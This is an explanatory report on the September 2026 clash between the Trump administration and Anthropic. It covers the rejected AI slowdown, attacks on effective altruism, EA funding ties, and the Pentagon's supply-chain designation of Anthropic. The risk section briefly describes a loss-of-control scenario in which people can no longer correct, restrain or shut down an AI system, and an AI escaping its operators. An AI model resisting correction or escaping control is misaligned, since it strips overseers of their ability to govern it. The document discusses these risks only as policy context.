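# The Trump administration's rejection of an AI slowdown and its attacks on Anthropic and effective altruism, September 2026

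## The dispute in outline and US AI policy since 2025

In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected a call from the heads of leading American AI companies to slow AI development. Officials in his administration then began to blame public fear of AI on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. In the second week of the month Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic because he thought that neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%, as Veiga reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down together, and several of his rivals backed him. Trump rejected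 the idea the next day, and on September 14 he called the danger "a hoax", according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. By September 15 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, which Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, interpreted as a sign that the administration had found a new villain. The attacks were still going on September 23, when Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, noted that the administration was united on this issue, though it is rarely united in what it says about AI.

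On September 13 Trump played down the need for his administration to hold AI development in check but accepted that AI needs some regulation, Veiga reported. The subject of the dispute was new, because American politicians had previously argued about AI in connection with data centers, utility bills, jobs, mental health and civil liberties. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, observed that the possibility of AI killing people, perhaps all of them, had made occasional headlines for years but had never taken hold in public debate the way climate change or nuclear war had.

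### The people and the companies

Trump set the administration's position himself, in social media posts and remarks to reporters. His vice president, JD Vance, had argued since early 2025 that heavy regulation would favor the dominant companies. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who advises Trump, was formerly the White House "AI czar"; Garekar credits him with shaping much of the administration's AI policy. At the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, both attacked effective altruism by name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, runs the department with the most direct authority over AI companies. In June 2026 he cleared Anthropic's Mythos model for release to companies and agencies after the government had blocked it, as Zimmermann reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026).

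Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call. Elon Musk, whose AI company is xAI, signaled agreement. The coalition was surprising because Altman gets along with neither Amodei nor Musk. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, did not join it. He considers the risks overblown, and he was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles when Trump telephoned him to talk about the "hoax".

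All the parties to this dispute had a stake in it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and Sacks is an investor. People on both sides can point to these interests, but doing so does little to settle whether AI is dangerous, since someone with money at stake may still be right.

### Risk, control and speed

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one. The firms that build frontier models are called frontier labs. A rule for frontier AI would therefore apply to a handful of companies and not to most businesses that only use AI.

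An existential risk is a risk that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. This includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important for themselves. Veiga sorts the scenarios into two kinds. In one, a hostile state or a criminal group uses AI as a weapon, for instance to create a disease that kills most of the world's population. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Existential risk and loss of control overlap but are not the same. An obedient AI could help a terrorist kill billions, and a system might escape its operators for a day and do little damage.

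There is no accepted estimate of how likely these outcomes are. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that machines would eventually take control. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including Amodei and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement shows that its signatories were concerned but gives no probability, and Coxon's 10% is one man's judgment. The most careful assessment that Veiga cites is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide. The report found that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". That is a poor basis for either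 a confident forecast of disaster or Trump's assurance that it is not going to happen.

The remedies also differ. A slowdown, also called pacing, deliberately reduces how fast AI capabilities grow. A pause stops that growth for a time. A ban forbids some kind of system outright, with no expiry date. If frontier labs would otherwise make a certain amount of progress in twelve months, the same progress would take twenty-four months under a slowdown to half speed and eighteen with a six-month pause. If the system this progress leads to were banned, the labs could never lawfully build it, though they could keep building everything short of it.

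In practice, people do not always keep these terms distinct. Kahn describes Amodei as calling for "a coordinated slowdown or pause" among frontier labs in democratic countries, while some members of Congress had suggested a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The difference matters to the administration's main objection, that China would overtake the United States, because how much of its lead America would lose depends on how long the delay lasts and whether Chinese labs accept one too. Many safety rules, such as a duty to report accidents, need not slow AI development much. Someone can therefore support those rules and oppose a slowdown, which was roughly Trump's position after his remarks of September 13.

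### Trump's AI policy in 2025

Trump's answer in September followed from a policy he set in his first days back in office. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government, and a later president can cancel it. Biden's order had set broad safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed his own order, GovCIO Media reported.

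The revocation of Biden's order and Trump's order of January 23 are often treated as one act, and Trump later wrote as if the second had revoked Biden's order. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, refers to Biden's order as already revoked. In the January 23 order, Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might stand in the way of the new policy. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and where that took time, to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. The order states its policy in one sentence: to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing,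 economic competitiveness and national security. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

The plan came out on July 23, 2025. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) counted more than 90 federal policy actions in it, under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The stated aim was again to win, and the government's own summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The plan is a set of recommendations to agencies, not a law, so it put no new duty on any AI company.

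Much of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, concerns removing rules. It recommended that agencies find and repeal regulations that needlessly hinder AI. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had opened under Biden, to check whether they burdened innovation. American diplomats were to oppose "burdensome regulations" in international bodies, a position relevant to Amodei's proposal for international safety standards. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprints the plan's introduction with comments from CNAS researchers. The introduction borrows its case against regulation from Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze a promising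 technology. Sacks made a version of the same argument against Amodei nineteen months later.

Yet the plan also contains much that AI safety researchers had wanted. The White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a frontier model produced a given output, and it proposed a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods of controlling AI systems. It wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models together with their developers for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It went further on biology. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on assurances.

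The reason given in the plan for research on control is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. This is a worry about reliability rather than about AI taking over. Still, a government that thought frontier models harmless would have had no reason to test them for such dangers, and nothing in the plan's treatment of these risks resembles the administration's language in September 2026.

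The third document deals with the states. Earlier in 2025, Congress considered barring them from regulating AI for ten years but dropped the idea. The July plan's middle position was that Washington should steer AI money away from states with burdensome rules but not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS researchers, saw the funding condition as an attempt to achieve by other means what Congress had refused.

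On December 11, 2025, Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His stated aim is global AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", and he makes three complaints about state laws. He argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders. His example of a law that encourages bias is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he thinks may force models to give false answers. A president cannot strike down a state law by decree, so Trump ordered officials to act against these laws in several ways.

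| Who | What Trump ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce secretary | Issue a notice that denies the listed states part of their remaining federal broadband money | 90 days |
| All agencies | Assess whether other grants can depend on a state not passing, or not enforcing, such laws | None |
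| Chair of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Chair of the FTC | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 90 days |
| The White House advisers on AI and on science | Draft a law for Congress that overrides conflicting state laws | None |

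Federal law forbids deceptive business practices and prevails over state law where the two conflict. The FTC item relies on the argument that a state that makes a company alter a truthful answer is making it deceive its customers. It is hard to establish that a rule against discrimination requires a model to say false things, and the order asserts only that Colorado's law "may" do so.

Trump also listed exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill his advisers were to draft, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions. The list does not include catastrophic risk from frontier models, though the order leaves room for "other topics".

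### Who can regulate AI in the United States

Congress has the widest power. It could require safety tests, license frontier models, order a pause, or override (preempt) state laws. A bill needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to overcome his veto. By mid-September 2026 lawmakers had not attempted a comprehensive AI statute, Garekar noted, although the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and voters were souring on AI. Legislation could also resolve an antitrust problem with Amodei's proposal. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and that might include a pact among labs to slow development. According to Kahn, Amodei said the labs would need a government exemption in some cases.

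Federal agencies can use only the powers that Congress has already given them, mostly for other purposes, but those powers reach quite far. In June 2026, three months before the administration refused to slow AI down, the government banned two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. It feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails, and it relied on export control law because there was no AI-specific safety law to apply. Export control law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, so a company cannot tell from it in advance what would satisfy the government. The president can direct how agencies use their existing powers, within the law, but he cannot create new ones by executive order. An order Trump issued in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

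States can still regulate AI as long as they respect the Constitution and Congress has not overridden them. California has an AI safety law, and on September 14, the day Trump spoke to Huang by phone, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

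## Effective altruism and its ties to AI companies, 2009 to 2025

Effective altruism (EA) began as a way of choosing charities. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini describes EA as treating charity and ethics like a math problem. The problem is usually how to save the most lives with a fixed sum, and many effective altruists rely on GiveWell, a charity evaluator, for the figures needed to solve it.

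| Program | Unit cost | Cost per life saved | Lives saved per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | 286 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child | $4,000 | 250 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination | $146 per infant | $4,500 | 222 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 182 |

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the costs, and the last column is calculated from them by division. The costs per life are estimated averages for grants from 2022 to 2024. On these figures, a donor who moves $1 million from nets to vitamin A saves about 100 more lives. However, GiveWell considers the evidence for vitamin A slightly weaker than the evidence for the other three programs because results vary from study to study, so a cautious donor might prefer the malaria medicine. Unit costs are a poor guide to how much it costs to save a life. Vaccinating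 an infant costs more than twenty times as much as providing a net, but it takes only about 31 vaccinated infants to save a life, compared with more than 900 nets, because most of the children who sleep under those nets would have survived anyway.

Scharpf (2026) complains in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that effective altruists "didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy". That is fair, since health economists compared treatments by cost long before 2009. EA's more distinctive step was to compare unrelated causes and ask people to plan their donations, and even their careers, around the results.

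### From malaria nets to AI

To compare malaria with factory farming or AI, effective altruists use three criteria: scale, tractability and neglectedness. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% increase in resources from one extra dollar)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because early money tends to achieve more. A $1 million grant adds 10% to the funding of a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1% to that of a field that spends $1 billion.

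Malaria scores well on scale, since it kills around 600,000 people a year, and on tractability, since researchers have tested nets and medicines in many trials. AI could in the worst case kill everyone, and in the 2010s very few people worked on preventing that. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, gave $500,000 to one of the first organizations to do so, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) says Open Philanthropy made that grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and announces another $3.75 million over three years. Those reservations reflect the weak tractability of AI safety, since nobody can run a trial that compares worlds with and without a given piece of safety research.

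Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, greatly increases the first factor, the scale of an extinction risk, by counting people who have not been born. For example, a funder might have $10 million to spend either on malaria nets, which would save about 1,800 lives, or on research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the research saves 800 lives in expectation (the number at stake multiplied by the probability), fewer than the nets. If the funder also counts a trillion people who would live in the future if humanity survives, and the facts about AI stay the same, the research saves about 100,000 lives in expectation, roughly 55 times as many as the nets.

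The standard objection is that such a calculation rests on a probability nobody knows. If the research lowers the risk by one in a billion instead, it saves about 1,000 lives in expectation and the nets again save more, even counting the trillion future people. No evidence could distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion here. Philosophers call a deeper problem fanaticism. For any good that a donor could certainly do, someone can describe an outcome so vast that even a minuscule chance of it has a higher expected value. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If you strictly maximize expected value, you will hand over the wallet as long as the promised reward is big enough.

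Ignoring small probabilities altogether does not solve the problem. If 100 million households each disregard a one-in-a-million danger, about 100 of them will suffer it. A better reply is that the people who worry most about AI do not think the danger is small. Jacob Coxon's estimate of 10% within a decade implies an expected loss of 800 million people who are alive today, and even 1% implies 80 million. Concern about losses on that scale does not depend on longtermism. The objection still matters to individual donors deciding where to give, because one grant has only a tiny chance of making the difference. It is a much weaker reason for a government to dismiss the risk, because a government's choices can affect the outcome far more than one grant can.

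Effective altruists kept funding global health after they took up AI, though Futrelle (2026), writing from the left in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, describes this history as an attempt to refine the logic of charity that turned into "something considerably stranger". Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, expected to spend about as much in 2026 on the health programs that GiveWell recommends as on AI safety. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) explains that the funder raised its 2026 commitment to these programs, which include malaria nets, vaccination and flour fortification, from $175 million to $1 billion. By GiveWell's estimates, Coefficient Giving's earlier funding for such programs had saved more than 100,000 lives.

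### Open Philanthropy's money and the OpenAI board seat

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, later started Open Philanthropy with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It mainly gives away the couple's fortune. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant, to be paid over three years, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other director for overseeing its safety and governance work.

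OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support. Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than about the money. Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be one of the organizations that determined the outcome, so it was worth having a voice there. It was willing to spend a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". Its forecast of OpenAI's importance has held up well. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so it was helping to pay for the development of a technology it worried about.

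Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also had personal ties at the time of the grant. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these conflicts of interest on the grant page. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and suspected that OpenAI valued the endorsement more than the money.

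Karnofsky gave up the board seat in 2021, and what he achieved with it is hard to know. An anonymous commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* credits him with pressing OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but concedes that influence on a board is difficult to prove. The commenter also disputes the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant.

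Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety later grew far beyond that one grant. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization. With this much money coming from one funder, AI safety researchers can easily share its mistakes, even though they are supposed to find other people's. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged this risk and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

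### Anthropic's investors and staff

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Much of Anthropic's early money came from people close to EA. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk, led a first round of $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested, according to Anthropic's announcement. The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the best-known effective altruist in business, led that round. Anthropic said that two of his close associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested.

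*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, about 70% of what the two rounds raised together. Anthropic no longer depended on FTX's money by the time of its stock market listing in November 2026. Its largest private investors then reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and well-known venture capital firms, none of which is an EA charity.

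The ties among staff have lasted longer. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, lists several:

- Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee, have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge.
- Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a post in 2019 entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".
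- Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed ten months later. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design Claude's character. The connection is more than social, because both jobs let them shape how the company handles safety.

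Scribner noted that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Askell said that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, quotes both remarks and disputes the impression they give. Daniela Amodei later drew a comparison with people who share parts of a political ideology but belong to no party.

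That comparison fits the evidence better than her first answer did. As young adults, she and her brother gave money through GiveWell, and he signed a public pledge that effective altruists founded. A person can do both without joining a movement or adopting its view of AI, and 30 conference registrations are few for a company of Anthropic's size. Still, Anthropic's links to EA are close and plainly stronger than its rivals', and its leaders have sometimes understated them. Some critics overstate them. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) describes some of the company's newly rich employees as effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". If a denial counts as hiding, no employee could disprove the charge.

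A more practical worry is that money may soon flow from AI companies to effective altruism. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In March 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' pledges at roughly $38 billion, nearly ten times all that Coefficient Giving had ever given.

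Some of this money could reach the nonprofits that are supposed to check Anthropic's safety claims. Karnofsky himself has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to potential outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but several other safety organizations have published no policy on gifts from AI company staff. Holly Elmore, who wants AI development stopped and runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of denying her group funds because it serves Anthropic's interests. Whether or not she is right about the motive, her complaint counts against the view that EA is a single campaign against AI.

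### The FTX fraud and the OpenAI board crisis

Bankman-Fried had taken up "earning to give", the EA idea that some people can do the most good by making a lot of money and donating it. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and billions of dollars of customers' deposits turned out to have gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised grants to many EA organizations. Some never received the money, and others faced demands to return it. In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers.

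The EA movement had gained from Bankman-Fried's fame and money, and his attitude to risk resembled an extreme form of the expected-value reasoning described above. EA did not advocate stealing, however, and fraud is common in cryptocurrency anyway. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, he was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so after ten rounds it is up by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Most effective altruists would refuse that bet, though a simple rule of maximizing expected value would favor taking it. The people who relied on FTX were also exposed to risks they had not agreed to take.

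The second blow came a year later, on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an EA charity. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable connection. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the settlement. During the crisis, the board also reportedly asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined.

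There is little evidence that effective altruists tried to wreck a successful company because they feared its technology, as many people concluded. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account is also mainly about trust. She said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. So safety was part of the dispute, at least for her, because the directors could not oversee it if they could not believe what they were told. EA helps explain why two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were on the board, but it does not explain the other two votes, which were needed for a majority.

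### Who effective altruists are

The best information on the movement's members comes from a 2024 survey with 2,078 respondents. About 70% identified as left or center left, 11.9% as center, 4.5% as right and 7.3% as libertarian. Men made up 68.8% and women 26.3%, three-quarters of respondents were white, and the average age was 32.4. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Earning to give was the main career strategy for 15% of respondents, fewer than the 18.5% who chose research.

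People chose whether to answer, and nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so it is impossible to check how representative the respondents were. Less committed members were probably less likely to take part. The number of respondents had also fallen sharply since *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567, of whom 76.6% leaned left and 2.9% right. Scandal does not seem to have driven the left out. Among the people whom the researchers could follow from one survey to the next, those on the left were about as likely to reappear as those in the center, and about a quarter of those on the left who reappeared had moved to the center left. The few respondents on the right were, if anything, the most likely to disappear. A modest bias in the sample could not produce such a large gap between left and right, so the left's dominance is not in doubt.

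## The administration and Anthropic, 2025 to early September 2026

### Sacks's accusation, October 2025

The quarrel between the administration and Anthropic began over state AI laws. In June 2025 Amodei came out against the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress was considering, and in September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the bill that became California's AI safety law. On October 13 the company's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing himself as a technological optimist who was also deeply afraid. Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and bore most of the blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

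Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it should restrain. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that it could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not. Amodei answered on October 21 with a statement that was mostly about where he and the administration agreed. Anthropic had praised the AI action plan, worked for the Defense Department, and would also have preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. To rebut the accusation, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which covers almost every start-up. This is a good answer as far as SB 53 is concerned, but it doesn't prove anything about Anthropic's motives.

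### The two uses Anthropic refused

At the time, the government was satisfied with Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than the public's. It could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical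 means of enforcing its terms.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. His memorandum had the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

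Amodei explained his refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary, giving different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, he objected mainly to the law, which only Congress or the courts could change. AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to stay within the law might permit a great deal that they never meant to allow.

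Hegseth gave his own reasons when he met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, and whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. His position rests on a serious principle, that in a democracy elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights. A commander cannot be expected to phone a software company in the middle of an operation. Michael later testified in writing that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

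Still, the principle only gives the Pentagon a reason to buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Hegseth instead threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. This designation is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defense work. Fortune (2026) noted that the government had reserved it for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and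 the second implied that the military could not do without it.

Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Michael responded on social media by calling him "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

### Trump's ban and Hegseth's remark about effective altruism

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as Hegseth's would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to dictate how the military fights, and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

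Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic and Amodei of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to strong-arm the military, and mocked the company's terms of service as the product of "defective altruism". He then directed his department to make the designation, and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Journalists quoted the line about effective altruism again in September 2026, when the administration was attacking the movement more broadly, but Hegseth wrote it almost seven months earlier, during this dispute.

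It was also a poor description of the dispute. In Lin's account of three months of emails, Amodei and Michael discussed surveillance, weapons and contract wording. Effective altruists are not the only people reluctant to help the government watch its own citizens. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs filed for Anthropic by the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic theologians, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers, among others.

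### The designations and their legal effect

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4, and the news was public by March 5. Hegseth had used two laws, each with its own definition of a supply-chain risk and its own route through the courts.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
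|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | A panel upheld the designation, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

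The designation under section 3252 had a narrower legal effect than Hegseth's post described. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services, as a contractor or subcontractor, for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, command and weapons. It gave Hegseth no power over civilian agencies. His post, read literally, barred an aircraft manufacturer from letting its accountants use Claude, but the designation did not give him the power to do that.

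Many people acted on the posts rather than the statute. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Federal Housing Finance Agency all moved to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

Michael had set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the outcome. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through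 the press", and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that his company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur while he was trying to finish a contract with it. The email makes much more sense if the designation was a way to pressure or punish Anthropic while the two men kept negotiating.

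By then the Pentagon had another supplier, OpenAI, which had announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memorandum to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" and attributed the government's hostility partly to his failure to support Trump. The government's lawyers later cited the memorandum as a reason for distrust. But it cannot have been one of Hegseth's reasons for the determination, which he signed on March 3, the day before an article revealed the memorandum.

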